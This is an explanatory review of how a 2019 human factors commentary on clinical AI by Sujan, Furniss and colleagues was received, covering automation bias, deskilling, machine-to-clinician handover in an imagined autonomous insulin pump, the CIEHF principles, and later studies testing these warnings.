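# Reception and influence of Dominic Furniss and colleagues' human factors arguments on clinical AI

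## What did Furniss and his colleagues argue?

Human factors, also called ergonomics, is the study of how people, tools, tasks and organisations work together, and its practitioners use it to design safer systems. Applied to artificial intelligence in medicine, it raises the question of whether a program that performs well on its own stays safe once doctors, nurses and patients have to work with it. Laboratory tests of the software leave that question open.

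Dominic Furniss is a senior human factors consultant at Human Reliability Associates, a British safety consultancy. He has a background in infusion devices, the pumps that deliver drugs into a patient's vein. His profile on Q, a health improvement network, lists his work at University College London on ECLIPSE, a research project about infusion practices and errors.

In November 2019, Mark Sujan, Furniss and seven co-authors published a short article, *Human factors challenges for the safe use of artificial intelligence*, in the journal BMJ Health & Care Informatics. They argued that an algorithm's safety in patient care depends on how the software fits into the work around it as well as on its accuracy. Sujan, the first author, worked at Warwick Medical School and at the same consultancy as Furniss. Three others came from the intensive care unit in Derby, one from NHS Digital (a national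 body responsible for health service technology in England) and one from computer science at the University of York. The remaining two, Kath and Howard Grundy, are listed as "Patient, Derby".

The Grundys did more than that label suggests. According to the contributor statement, they developed the idea with Sujan and Furniss and wrote the first draft. Sujan drafted the later revisions, and all nine authors commented. Furniss was therefore one of four people behind the idea, and the article doesn't identify any single argument as his. Funding came from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, a partnership between the University of York and the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity.

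The article is a commentary and presents no new data. Much of its support comes from aviation, cars and older kinds of computerised decision support, so the strength of its argument depends on how well those cases apply to a hospital ward.

### From the algorithm to the ward

The argument starts from the typical study of 2019, which compared a neural network with doctors on one narrow task, such as telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones. The software often did better. Sujan and colleagues accept this, but they note that samples were often small, that few trials followed patients forward in time and that developers ran most of the evaluations. Independent evaluations did not always confirm the reported performance. In one audit, 23 symptom checkers for patients listed the correct diagnosis first in only about a third of test cases.

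That audit also used test cases, so it is evidence about developers' claims, while the main argument is about how AI changes work. AI will rarely deliver care by itself. It will join a clinical system made up of staff, patients, equipment, procedures and organisation. Human factors researchers had learned from factories and cockpits that when automation takes over work, it also changes what people do. Somebody now has to watch the machine, judge its output and step in when it fails, and people can make new kinds of mistakes in doing so. A test of the algorithm alone cannot reveal these mistakes because it doesn't include those tasks.

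Stated that way, the claim is hard to dispute. The size of the new risks is still an open question, and the borrowed evidence matters for answering it.

### Automation bias

The article's best-supported warning is about automation bias, or relying too much on automated output. This bias leads people to miss problems the machine did not flag (errors of omission) and to follow its wrong advice (errors of commission). The article opens with the example of a China Airlines Boeing 747 that had an engine fail near San Francisco in 1985. The autopilot compensated without alerting the crew, who discovered the failure only when they disengaged the autopilot and the aircraft rolled into a dive.

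Earlier in 2019, Challen, Denny and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, had already described how a busy clinician might stop looking for alternatives once a usually reliable system had called a lesion low-risk. Sujan and colleagues cite that article, but for its discussion of training data and bias. They also treat automation bias and complacency as one phenomenon, whereas *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental work, notes that researchers had typically studied the two separately. In that literature, complacency is mainly a failure to monitor automation when other tasks compete for a person's attention. This describes a nurse watching several pumps better than a radiologist reading one scan.

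The article's clinical evidence comes from decision support, software that offers a doctor an interpretation or a warning. In a 2003 study by Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti, doctors who were not cardiologists read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Correct computer interpretations made the doctors more accurate, but incorrect ones cut their accuracy from 56% to 48%.

The second figure, a rise in prescribing errors of "around one-third" when decision support failed, comes from *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues gave 120 medical students nine invented cases each on a simulated prescribing system. Each case included one clearly unsafe prescription. From the study's counts, students missed it in about 49% of cases without decision support and 8% with correct alerts. When the system gave no alert for the real error and a false one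 for a safe drug, they missed the error in 78% of cases. The "third" is a difference in percentage points (33 in the simpler cases, 29 overall), and the relative increase is nearer 60%. The false alerts had an even larger effect on the safe drug, which students left out in 64% of cases, against 7% without support, even though the experimenters had told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference.

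If anything, the 2019 article understates this study's findings. But the same results limit what the study can show, because correct alerts helped a great deal. If these rates held, the system would have to be wrong in more than half of all cases before students missed more errors with it than without it. Counting false alarms as well lowers that threshold to about a third. The harm from automation bias has to be weighed against the benefit of correct alerts, and the balance depends on how often the tool fails in real use. The participants were also students working at a screen, with no real patient.

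Sujan and colleagues also say that complex tasks and heavy workload make over-reliance more likely, citing Lyell and Coiera's 2017 review, *Automation bias and verification complexity*. The prescribing experiment, which Lyell and Coiera also worked on, found no effect of complexity or interruptions. Sujan and colleagues do not discuss this mismatch. Lyell and Coiera cautioned that few of the studies they reviewed had reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition.

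According to the 2019 article, 49 experienced drivers learned the limits of a partly autonomous car, commuted in it for a week, and by the end were spending about 80% of their time on phones, books and documents. The original study is less alarming. In *How will drivers interact with vehicles of the future?*, Burnett, Large and Salanitri (2019) used a driving simulator on five consecutive days. They asked people to bring whatever they might like to do in an automated car and let them do it while the car drove, telling them only that they might have to resume control "given appropriate notice". Attention to these activities was already about 70% on the first day and passed 80% on the fifth, so most of the 80% reflects what people do when an experimenter lets them look away, rather than a change over the week.

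Other results from the simulator support the argument better. On the fourth day the researchers simulated thick fog and gave drivers ten seconds to take over, yet drivers' trust ratings had risen further by the fifth day. As the week went on, drivers increasingly spent a 60-second warning putting their things away at leisure instead of preparing to drive. In the ten seconds after a scheduled takeover, they wandered in their lane and varied their speed, although they did so less with practice.

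### Loss of skill

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice when a machine takes over the task. In their 2019 article, Furniss and his colleagues ask whether radiographers will lose expertise if they see only the images that an AI system has picked out for them, instead of the broad daily mix on which they now train. They add that developers often train and check their algorithms against human readings, so if the readers get worse, the data for the next generation of algorithms may get worse too.

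They offer no measurements for either fear. Four members of the project gave an analogy in a follow-up paper, *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Sujan, Furniss and colleagues, 2020), which they presented at a safety engineering symposium in York in February 2020. The paper describes a 2014 simulator experiment with 16 airline pilots who normally flew highly automated Boeing 747-400s. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control had mostly survived, but their thinking skills, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed, had held up less well. A study of 16 pilots is weak evidence about radiographers, but if medicine is similar, clinicians might keep their hand skills and lose some of the judgement they need when the system is wrong.

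### The insulin pump

The most concrete part of the argument is a scenario about an imagined intensive care pump at level 5, the top of the car industry's automation scale, which starts at 0. The conference paper borrows this scale and places pumps already in use, which could check the identity of drug and patient, at level 2. The patient in the scenario is 68, has type 2 diabetes, and has developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after pneumonia. A nurse loads the syringe, barcodes confirm the match, and the pump starts the insulin without further human confirmation. It then measures blood sugar continuously and adjusts the dose, within set limits, to a pattern it has learned from this patient.

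If the patient's blood sugar stops responding, control has to pass to a person, along with enough information to act on. This is a handover, the term hospitals already use when one clinician or team passes a patient to another. Staff have scripts for these handovers, such as SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation), and in the 2019 article Furniss and his colleagues ask whether machines need an equivalent.

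The first difficulty is deciding when the pump should raise the alarm. If it waits until the patient's blood sugar is clearly out of control, the nurse takes over a patient who is already in trouble. An early warning gives the nurse time to prepare but relies on a prediction that may be wrong. A unit full of pumps that warn too readily will also overload its staff. In driving, even a few seconds matter. The conference paper cites research in which distracted drivers needed up to eight seconds to regain full control, during which a car at motorway speed travels more than 200 metres.

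In the conference paper, Furniss and his colleagues also ask whom the pump should alert. A loud alarm reaches the nurse nearby, while a text message could reach a doctor elsewhere in the hospital. An alert that signals only that the pump has failed to control blood sugar leaves the nurse to work out what happened. In the design they suggest, the software predicts that it will lose control, puts an alert on the electronic record, sounds an alarm and prompts the nurse to take over. The nurse can then see the reason, the history of doses and a forecast.

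This is a sensible specification, but it assumes that the software can detect the limits of its own competence. Sujan and colleagues say in the 2019 article only that this "might be achievable". In one of their examples, a patient with sepsis needs tighter control of blood sugar than usual, but the pump doesn't detect this and so sounds no alarm. A handover procedure doesn't help in this case, and the patient's safety depends on a clinician noticing the problem.

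To notice, the clinician needs situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A pump that works silently for hours does little to maintain that awareness, and one that reports every adjustment adds to the noise from the others. Furniss and his colleagues therefore argue in the 2019 article that designers cannot decide what one pump should display by studying that pump alone. The pump can also lack information. If a nurse gives another drug by hand and nobody enters it in the record, the pump adjusts insulin as though the drug had not been given. Furniss and his colleagues apply the hospital saying "if it's not documented, it didn't happen" to this problem.

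Patients may notice a problem, such as a loose needle, before any sensor does, but they need somebody to tell. In their 2019 article, Furniss and his colleagues asked whether hospitals will use automation to give each nurse more patients, and whether nurses will end up tending machines, like the lone employee at a row of supermarket self-checkouts. They also reported the cardiologist Eric Topol's opposite hope, that AI will free clinicians to spend more time on care. They left the question open, and in 2019 they had no evidence that could have settled it.

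### How the team studied the pump

The conference paper describes how the team produced much of this detail. They first broke the existing infusion process down into its component tasks, a method called hierarchical task analysis. They then used SHERPA, a technique for predicting the mistakes people could make at each step of a task, and drew a second map of the process with the autonomous pump in place. A consultant anaesthetist, an intensive care nurse and a pharmacist took part in the analysis, and the team interviewed ten more clinicians about the pump's likely effects. This work gives the argument some empirical basis, but the clinicians were judging a machine that none of them had used, and the paper doesn't include a count of predicted errors or a breakdown of the interviews.

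Its most useful addition concerns everyday adaptation. Nurses on the unit sometimes gave a drug before a doctor had prescribed it and followed up on the paperwork afterwards. They weighed the drug's risk, the urgency and whether a doctor was free. This broke protocol but also kept the unit running. A pump that could not start without an electronic prescription would enforce the rule, but it might delay treatment or lead staff to adopt a new, unexamined workaround. A safety analysis that looks only for malfunctions would miss this danger, because the pump would be working as its designers intended. The team's proposed pump would require a prescription but allow a manual override, then remind the doctor to complete the order.

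In the conference paper, Furniss and his colleagues observe that a nurse who now needs to know how to load and program a pump would have to learn how an autonomous one can go wrong. In one example, the software puts the odds at 70 to 30 in favour of moving the patient to a different insulin scale, makes the change and displays a marker to show that the decision was uncertain. Somebody must know how to respond to the marker, and they suggest that hospitals might need specialist AI nurses. They call the evidence "far from clear" for explanations of the software's decisions and other proposed defences against automation bias.

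The paper ends by discussing the standards then available to manufacturers, which included ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, and NHS Digital's clinical safety standards. According to Sujan and colleagues, these dealt mainly with technical matters and "do not cover human factors and service issues". They added that many of the companies entering the market had no background in safety-critical engineering and might not know the standards. They called on NHSX, then a new government unit for health technology, and the Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF), the profession's UK body, to produce guidance. The CIEHF later published a white paper on AI in healthcare.

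## Who has built on the paper, and for what?

The most direct successor to the 2019 article is *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI*, a white paper that the CIEHF published in September 2021. Mark Sujan led the work. He was also first author of the 2019 article and of the 2020 conference paper, in which he and his colleagues had asked the CIEHF for guidance. A few months after the white paper came out, Sujan, Pool and Salmon (2022) condensed it into four pages in *Eight human factors and ergonomics principles for healthcare artificial intelligence*, published in the same journal as the 2019 article. The white paper doesn't cite the conference paper or mention its request, so it is unclear whether the CIEHF was responding to that request or Sujan was continuing his earlier work.

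Furniss is not an author of either document or one of the white paper's 25 named contributors, but those contributors do include Sean White of NHS Digital, one of his eight co-authors on the 2019 article. Furniss appears only in the references, which list the 2019 article and a 2020 study of how intensive care staff give infusions, which he led and wrote with six of the same co-authors. That study used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which maps how the parts of everyday work affect one another. The white paper recommends the method to developers because it makes them ask how an autonomous pump will communicate with nurses, doctors and the electronic record, as well as whether it can control blood sugar.

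According to the University of York's project page, *Human Factors in the Design and Use of AI in Healthcare (HF/AI)*, people from regulatory bodies explained what guidance they needed and commented on the white paper as it took shape, while a CIEHF special interest group on digital health and AI developed the text. The white paper's stated aim is to start a conversation, and it is explicitly not a how-to guide, so it is less practical than the conference paper's appeal might suggest. A company new to safety-critical engineering would learn which questions to ask but would need to find detailed methods elsewhere.

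### From challenges to principles

The white paper sets out eight principles. Most have a recognisable ancestor in the team's earlier work.

| Principle | What the white paper asks for | Earlier counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | AI that supports people's grasp of events and does not erode it | The pump that tells nurses too little or too much |
| Workload | A check on whether AI adds work as well as removing it | Heavy workload as a cause of over-reliance |
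| Automation bias | Defences against uncritical reliance | The best-supported warning of 2019 |
| Explanation and trust | AI that explains its behaviour and lets users query it | A possible defence against automation bias, discussed in 2020 |
| Human-AI teaming | AI with good teamworking behaviour | Handover |
| Training | Chances to practise skills, and a basic grasp of how the AI works | Deskilling |
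| Relationships between staff and patients | Attention to whether AI draws staff away from patients | The open question of whether AI would free nurses' time |
| Ethical issues | Fairness, privacy, autonomy, benefit and harm | Biased training data |

CIEHF cites the 2019 article only once, for its central claim that human factors problems will become prominent when algorithms join clinical teams. It also repeats, almost unchanged and without citation, the article's question about radiographers who see only the images an AI has selected and the hospital saying about undocumented care.

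The central claim had gained better evidence by 2021. The white paper describes a Google Health system for detecting diabetic eye disease, which had matched specialists in a retrospective test. When clinics in Thailand adopted it, it rejected many photographs as too poor to grade, including some that human readers could have used. Staff retook pictures, patients waited longer, and backlogs built up when the internet slowed. An endnote reports a clearer case from Denmark, which deserved more space. An AI tool that analysed emergency calls had detected a larger share of cardiac arrests than the call handlers did, with slightly more false alarms. In a later randomised trial, handlers who had the tool's support were not significantly better at recognising arrests than those without it. The tool's accuracy did not predict the performance of the people using it, which is close to what the 2019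 article had argued in principle.

The white paper is a little more careful about automation bias than its predecessor. It warns that blaming an accident on automation bias can reflect hindsight bias, and advises designers to look instead for patterns in how people and machines interact. But it still treats automation bias and complacency as the same thing.

The white paper's advice on explanation is harder to accept as it stands. In 2020 the team thought it unclear whether explanations reduce automation bias, but a year later the white paper's principle was that AI applications should explain themselves in order to reduce it. The body of the white paper says only that explanation can "potentially" do so. It recommends a dialogue in which a clinician could ask why the system did not reach a different conclusion, or what would happen if one value changed. This design is plausible, but the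 white paper doesn't cite a trial in which it made clinicians less likely to follow wrong advice.

The white paper says more about workload than the 2019 paper, which discussed it mainly because busy people rely on machines. The white paper adds that machines can also create work, and cites electronic records as a warning. In one American emergency department, doctors spent around 40% of their time entering data and less than 30% on direct patient care, and researchers estimated that a doctor might click a mouse 4,000 times in a busy ten-hour shift. An AI tool that depends on hand-entered data could make this worse.

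The white paper also suggests ways to measure some of the problems that the 2019 article had only raised as concerns. To test situation awareness, for instance, researchers can freeze a simulation and question the clinician about the situation. A developer could repeat this with several versions of a pump display and compare the answers. The white paper goes further than the earlier work in one respect, by adopting a theory in which awareness is spread across people and machines and the AI has to be "situationally aware". In practice, this means specifying what information the pump needs, such as which other drugs the patient is receiving, as well as what the nurse needs.

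### What became of handover and deskilling

Handover was one of the most developed parts of the 2019 argument, but it has no section in the white paper. The chapter on teaming instead applies an existing general model of teamwork, in which good teams share leadership, monitor one another's work, back each other up, adapt and put the team first. Back-up behaviour is the closest of these to handover, but the chapter mostly discusses AI relieving an overloaded human, whereas the dangerous case in the insulin scenario is a human taking over from the AI.

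In the 2022 summary, Sujan and colleagues restore handover, making it part of human-AI teaming and citing the 2019 article for it. They say the AI must be able to recognise that it needs to hand over and then do so effectively. They suggest adapting the structured scripts that clinicians already use to hand over injured patients, which cover age, time, mechanism, injuries, signs and treatments. The 2019 article had made much the same suggestion with a different script, and in 2022 developing one for AI was still only a suggestion.

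Deskilling received fuller treatment, under the heading of training. The 2019 article had only raised it as a worry, but CIEHF cited earlier research for the claim that "smart" infusion pumps had weakened some nurses' ability to calculate doses. The white paper adds that ambulance call handlers might stop recognising the breathing sounds of cardiac arrest if software does it for them. Regular manual practice might preserve such skills, but the white paper acknowledges that this could be hard to arrange and suggests simulation as a backup. The 2022 summary adds that staff should have protected time for training within working hours.

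Treating skill loss as a training problem implies that a course might fix it, when it results from how a hospital divides work between people and machines. The white paper does say that training should not distract from good design, but it omits the related concern from 2019 that later algorithms would have worse training data. Simulation would address that concern only if it kept readers as skilled as they are now.

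The summary also raises a problem that the eight headings don't cover. An AI system can log everything it does, and clinicians may reasonably wonder who will read the log after an accident. Sujan and colleagues argue that clinicians may be less willing to trust and accept the system if they are presumed to be at fault unless they can prove otherwise.

Sujan has since also worked on safety assurance, and other researchers have used that work. *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a systematic review of qualitative studies, includes interviews by Sujan and colleagues with 26 people, six of them nurses or pharmacists, about the safety of healthcare AI. Because these interviews are later research, their inclusion shouldn't count as influence of the 2019 article.

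### Independent researchers

A citation count doesn't separate Sujan's citations of his own work from those by other researchers, and it counts a passing mention the same as an experiment that builds on the article. The sentences in which other researchers cite the article are more informative.

Asan and Choudhury, of the Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey, cite the 2019 article in three sentences of *Research Trends in Artificial Intelligence Applications in Human Factors Health Care* (2021). They searched 24 journals and nine conference proceedings in human factors and found 48 studies of healthcare AI published from 2010 to 2020. In the first sentence, they cite the article as an example of work that acknowledges human factors challenges such as bias and usability, and to support the complaint that user-centred design gets too little attention. In the other two, they cite it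 on the history of "automation surprises", when a machine behaves in a way its operator did not expect, and to support the point that good performance requires good situation awareness.

Asan and Choudhury cite the article as background and neither test nor dispute anything in it. For evidence of automation bias, the article's strongest subject, they cite the aviation experiments and Lyell and Coiera's review directly.

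Asan and Choudhury's findings are more useful to the argument than their citations of it. Even in journals devoted to human factors, 18 of the 48 studies were mainly about developing an algorithm and gave little attention to the people who would use it. Only five compared their AI with a clinical or baseline standard, and five with clinicians. Most took place in controlled settings that did not resemble real clinical work, a problem Asan and Choudhury call a lack of "ecological validity". Sujan and his co-authors had made a similar complaint about medical AI research in general. The review supports it with a count from human factors, a field that might have been expected to do better, but it did not cover medical or informatics journals.

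In *Human Factors and Organizational Issues in Health Informatics*, Kushniruk and Kaufman (2025) review work from 2022 and 2023. They cite the 2022 summary of the eight principles several times but don't examine any of the principles. The summary appears mostly in a cluster of references showing that interest in AI and human factors is growing. They also cite it once for the use of AI to analyse human factors data, which it doesn't discuss. The brief treatment is understandable, since a search for "human factors" in those two years returned 65,710 results. A citation index would still record the summary as cited, despite how little the review engages with it.

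### Similar concerns without a citation

Other work resembles the 2019 article but does not cite it. Choudhury (2022), in *Toward an Ecologically Valid Conceptual Framework for the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a model of how clinicians interact with AI. The model links workload, situation awareness and expectations of the technology to trust, perceived patient safety and willingness to use the system. Choudhury also warns about deskilling and about judging AI outside real clinical conditions. The paper's 110 references do not include the 2019 article.

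Choudhury knew of the article, having co-written the mapping review that cited it a year earlier, so it may have influenced the framework. But the framework has a different purpose. Its main outcome is whether clinicians intend to use AI, and it treats safety as something they perceive. A nurse who completely trusted a faulty pump could score well on both, even though Sujan, Furniss and the others saw such misplaced trust as the problem.

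DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for reporting early clinical trials of AI decision support, is closer in purpose. Its developers used a consensus process with 151 experts from 20 stakeholder groups. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a review of such frameworks, lists human factors evaluation as one of DECIDE-AI's four main concerns, alongside clinical utility, safety and preparation for larger trials. The checklist, which *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces, asks researchers to describe the intended users and how the system will fit into the care pathway. It also suggests that the abstract name the human factors evaluated. A trial that followed the guideline would have to report some of what the 2019 article found missing.

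The documented connection, however, is between the guideline and the white paper. Baptiste Vasey, the guideline's first author, contributed to the white paper, and CIEHF cites a 2021 announcement of DECIDE-AI as a sign of growing agreement that AI studies need human factors evidence. People in the two projects therefore knew of each other's work, but that doesn't establish that the 2019 article shaped the guideline. With 151 experts involved, the demand for human factors evidence could have come from many sources.

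The most recent parallel is *The Cognitive Transaction*, in which Warner, Stucky and colleagues (2026) called in September 2026 for research on how anaesthetists decide, within seconds and in the middle of an operation, what to do with an AI's prediction. They want researchers to study this under realistic conditions instead of studying the model in isolation. They argue that over-reliance, poorly calibrated trust and badly designed displays will persist however accurate the model becomes. All of this would fit in the 2019 article, which is not among their 26 references. They draw instead on older research into automation and operating rooms, including a 1996 study of how staff adapted to new technology there. One of their headings is "The Gap Nobody Is Naming", although the team in Derby had described a similar gap in intensive care seven years earlier.

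Warner and colleagues accept lessons from aviation as a starting point but consider them insufficient, because an AI risk score differs from most instrument readings. If a monitor shows a patient's blood oxygen at 88%, the anaesthetist can check it against other signs. A predicted risk of 0.73 concerns an event that may never happen, and nothing in the room can confirm it at the time. This counts against some of the reasoning in the 2019 article, which relied heavily on examples of pilots and drivers, who could in principle have looked at their instruments or the road. If Warner and colleagues are right, telling clinicians to monitor the machine more closely will help less with a risk score than with an insulin pump, whose effect on blood sugar a nurse can measure.

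## Have later studies borne out its warnings?

Since 2019, researchers have studied automation bias many times and mostly confirmed the article's warning about it. They have much less evidence on deskilling, and very little on a machine handing control to a clinician. They did not set out to test the article itself, and several of their experiments build on the same older automation research that Sujan, Furniss and their co-authors used. The results therefore help show whether the article was right, but they give little evidence of who read it.

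### Wrong advice

One of the most useful experiments used AI models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave clinicians nine written cases of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure and asked whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The clinicians came from 13 US states, according to The Hospitalist, a news magazine for hospital doctors. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

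Clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with an ordinary model and its explanations than without AI. With biased predictions they were 11.3 points less accurate, and explanations did not restore the lost accuracy, according to a summary by Patient Safety Learning (2023), a British charity. Taken at face value, these figures imply that such a model would lower clinicians' accuracy overall if its bias affected more than about 28% of the patients it assessed.

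The explanations failed even though they revealed the bias. They highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. This casts some doubt on the CIEHF's principle on explanation, although Jabbour and colleagues did not test the kind of dialogue that the CIEHF had recommended. Simple visual explanations have had disappointing results elsewhere too. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. The AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a visual explanation raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

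In a more recent trial of a language model, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received its ordinary suggestions. For the other, the researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the university's announcement of a talk on the trial, puts the loss of accuracy at 14 percentage points "relative to unassisted physicians".

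That description of the comparison is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, makes clear that the other group also had AI, but without the planted errors. Some of the 14-point gap may therefore come from good advice that one group missed, so the trial cannot show whether physicians with a faulty chatbot do worse than physicians with none. It does show that 20 hours of training did not fully protect physicians from the chatbot's errors.

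The most dramatic figures have the same limitation. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The 30% error rate in those 40 suggestions is far higher than a hospital would tolerate, and no patient depended on the readings.

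In a smaller study that did compare readers with and without AI, ten breast-screening readers from the National Health Service each examined 60 cases both ways while researchers tracked their eyes. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. These were errors of omission, the kind that the 2019 article illustrated with the silent autopilot. The researchers had deliberately included many AI mistakes in the test, so the size of the drop does not predict what would happen in a screening clinic.

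### Why clinicians follow it

The 2019 article named complex tasks and heavy workload as causes of over-reliance, but on thin evidence. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments, 11 of them in healthcare, with 19,774 participants in total, and list more causes. Time pressure seems to matter. In one experiment, people with less time for their final decision stayed closer to the AI's answer, although they resisted it more on tasks that demanded reasoning. Overly complicated explanations can also add to the mental load and worsen over-reliance.

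Expertise offers the most consistent protection against false advice. In a study of wound assessment by 210 professionals, most of them nurses, those with better diagnostic skills or specific training in wound care were less likely to accept it. Knowledge of AI has a less straightforward effect. In a study of national security decisions, people who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and only those with extensive knowledge struck a reasonable balance. If clinicians are similar, a short course on AI might move some of them from distrusting it to relying on it too much.

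People are also more likely to follow an AI's wrong answer if they see it before forming their own. Requiring them to commit to an answer first can reduce over-reliance, but participants in one experiment liked and trusted systems that did this less, which is a problem for companies selling them to hospitals.

Romeo and Conti also include three studies that found no general automation bias. In one, on employment decisions, people followed the algorithm mainly when it agreed with their existing stereotypes. Sánchez describes another experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy about equally in both cases. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to follow confident advice. However, Romeo and Conti report one study in which people over-relied on AI but not on human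 teammates, so the question is still open. If the tendency is general, a hospital that replaced a chatbot with advice from a consultant might not remove the problem.

### Detection rates after the AI is switched off

Budzyń and colleagues' *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025) reported the first direct measurements of deskilling from medical AI, and was the only study of its kind that Sánchez found. It covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland that had introduced software to highlight possible polyps on the screen. It looked only at colonoscopies done without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

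Before, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%), compared with 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The difference of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for other factors.

This before-and-after comparison can't establish that the AI caused the fall. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure, or detection may have varied with the season or been declining already. A group of similar endoscopists who never received the software would have shown whether rates were falling anyway. Three months is also too short to tell whether the loss lasts.

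Even if the AI was responsible, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. These endoscopists were still doing colonoscopies, but they may have become less watchful after getting used to AI helping them look. That is closer to complacency than to losing a skill through lack of practice, which was the concern raised about radiographers in the 2019 article. The Polish study didn't test the effect of lost practice, and it included no trainees.

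The possible loss also has to be weighed against the software's benefits when it is on. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, similar software raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, and in another with 1,058 patients the rate rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. Both gains are larger than the Polish loss. However, most of the extra adenomas in the first trial were small, and neither trial measured cancers prevented. On these figures, a clinic that always used the software would probably find more adenomas than it would without it. The loss would affect patients examined when the software was off or broken, or after their endoscopist had moved to a hospital without it.

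### Sharing the work in intensive care

In *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024) asked how people and AI should divide the work in intensive care, the setting for the article's insulin pump. They analysed the tasks in six units, interviewed 25 physicians and 36 nurses, and surveyed 19 data scientists in three rounds, showing them the group's answers each time.

Both groups wanted AI to monitor patients' data with no human input except when something went wrong. The data scientists thought AI could do documentation and data analysis, but that a person would make the work more reliable. They wanted a human always to lead prescribing and diagnosis, and they split 53% to 47% on whether to use AI for diagnosis at all. Neither group wanted AI to take over conversations with patients.

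The autonomous pump monitors blood sugar, which most respondents would automate, and then changes the dose, which they would not.

The agreement is weaker than it looks. Bienefeld and colleagues equate one data scientist with 9.1% of the answers and two with 18.2%, which implies about 11 answers to these questions instead of 19. On that reading, the consensus for automated monitoring came from eight people and passed the 70% threshold because one of them changed their mind. One data scientist defended automated monitoring by saying that if the system fails at times, "it's not that patients will die from this". Both this study and the Derby team's interviews collected opinions about what would work, and neither measured what happened to patients.

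In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, the broadest source of measurements, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. About 86% reported positive results, on outcomes ranging from diagnostic accuracy to whether users liked the tool. Strong and colleagues warn against reading that figure as an estimate of clinical benefit. Most of the studies concerned diagnosis, often in controlled settings, and few measured effects on patients.

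Their review supports the article's main claim, that automation changes people's work as well as reducing it. Clinicians using AI had to verify its output, settle disagreements, deal with false alarms and explain the system to colleagues. Specialists who check hospital coding called the software's version a "rough draft" that they corrected and remained responsible for. Studies that measure only time saved can miss this work.

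### Handover

Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026), in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, tested something close to the machine handover script that the article had asked about. In their laboratory task, participants worked under time pressure and interruptions, then wrote a report for whoever would take over. The software turned each report and the automatic event log into a common list of facts, matched them up, removed outdated information, marked conflicts and recorded where each fact came from. A language model then wrote the handover.

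Across 13 such handovers, the combined version preserved more useful information than either the report or the log alone. A language model given both sources and asked only for a summary preserved about as much, but passed on substantially more misinformation. These results bear on the article's warning that, to the pump, anything undocumented "didn't happen". A log holds only what the equipment recorded, while the person leaving knows what they did by hand and what they planned to do next. In a hospital, software of this kind might add the manually given drug to the handover, provided the nurse mentioned it.

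The study still differs considerably from the insulin scenario. The outgoing worker was a person, the task was not clinical, and Bishop and colleagues calculated how much searching a report would save a successor but did not test this by having anyone take over. Their method applies only after somebody has decided to hand over, so it doesn't help a pump detect that it is losing control or determine how early to warn the nurse.

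### Would less human involvement be safer?

Most of the evidence so far concerns clinicians who trust AI too much, but they can also trust it too little. Strong and colleagues found studies in which clinicians dismissed alerts or were reluctant to use a tool, and others in which they lost trust in a system after a few errors even though it was performing as expected.

In a 2024 trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians complex written cases, with or without access to GPT-4. Physicians with access had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked it the wrong questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation. GPT-4 is now an old model.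 If later models are more accurate and physicians use them in the same way, the gap between the model alone and physicians using it will have widened.

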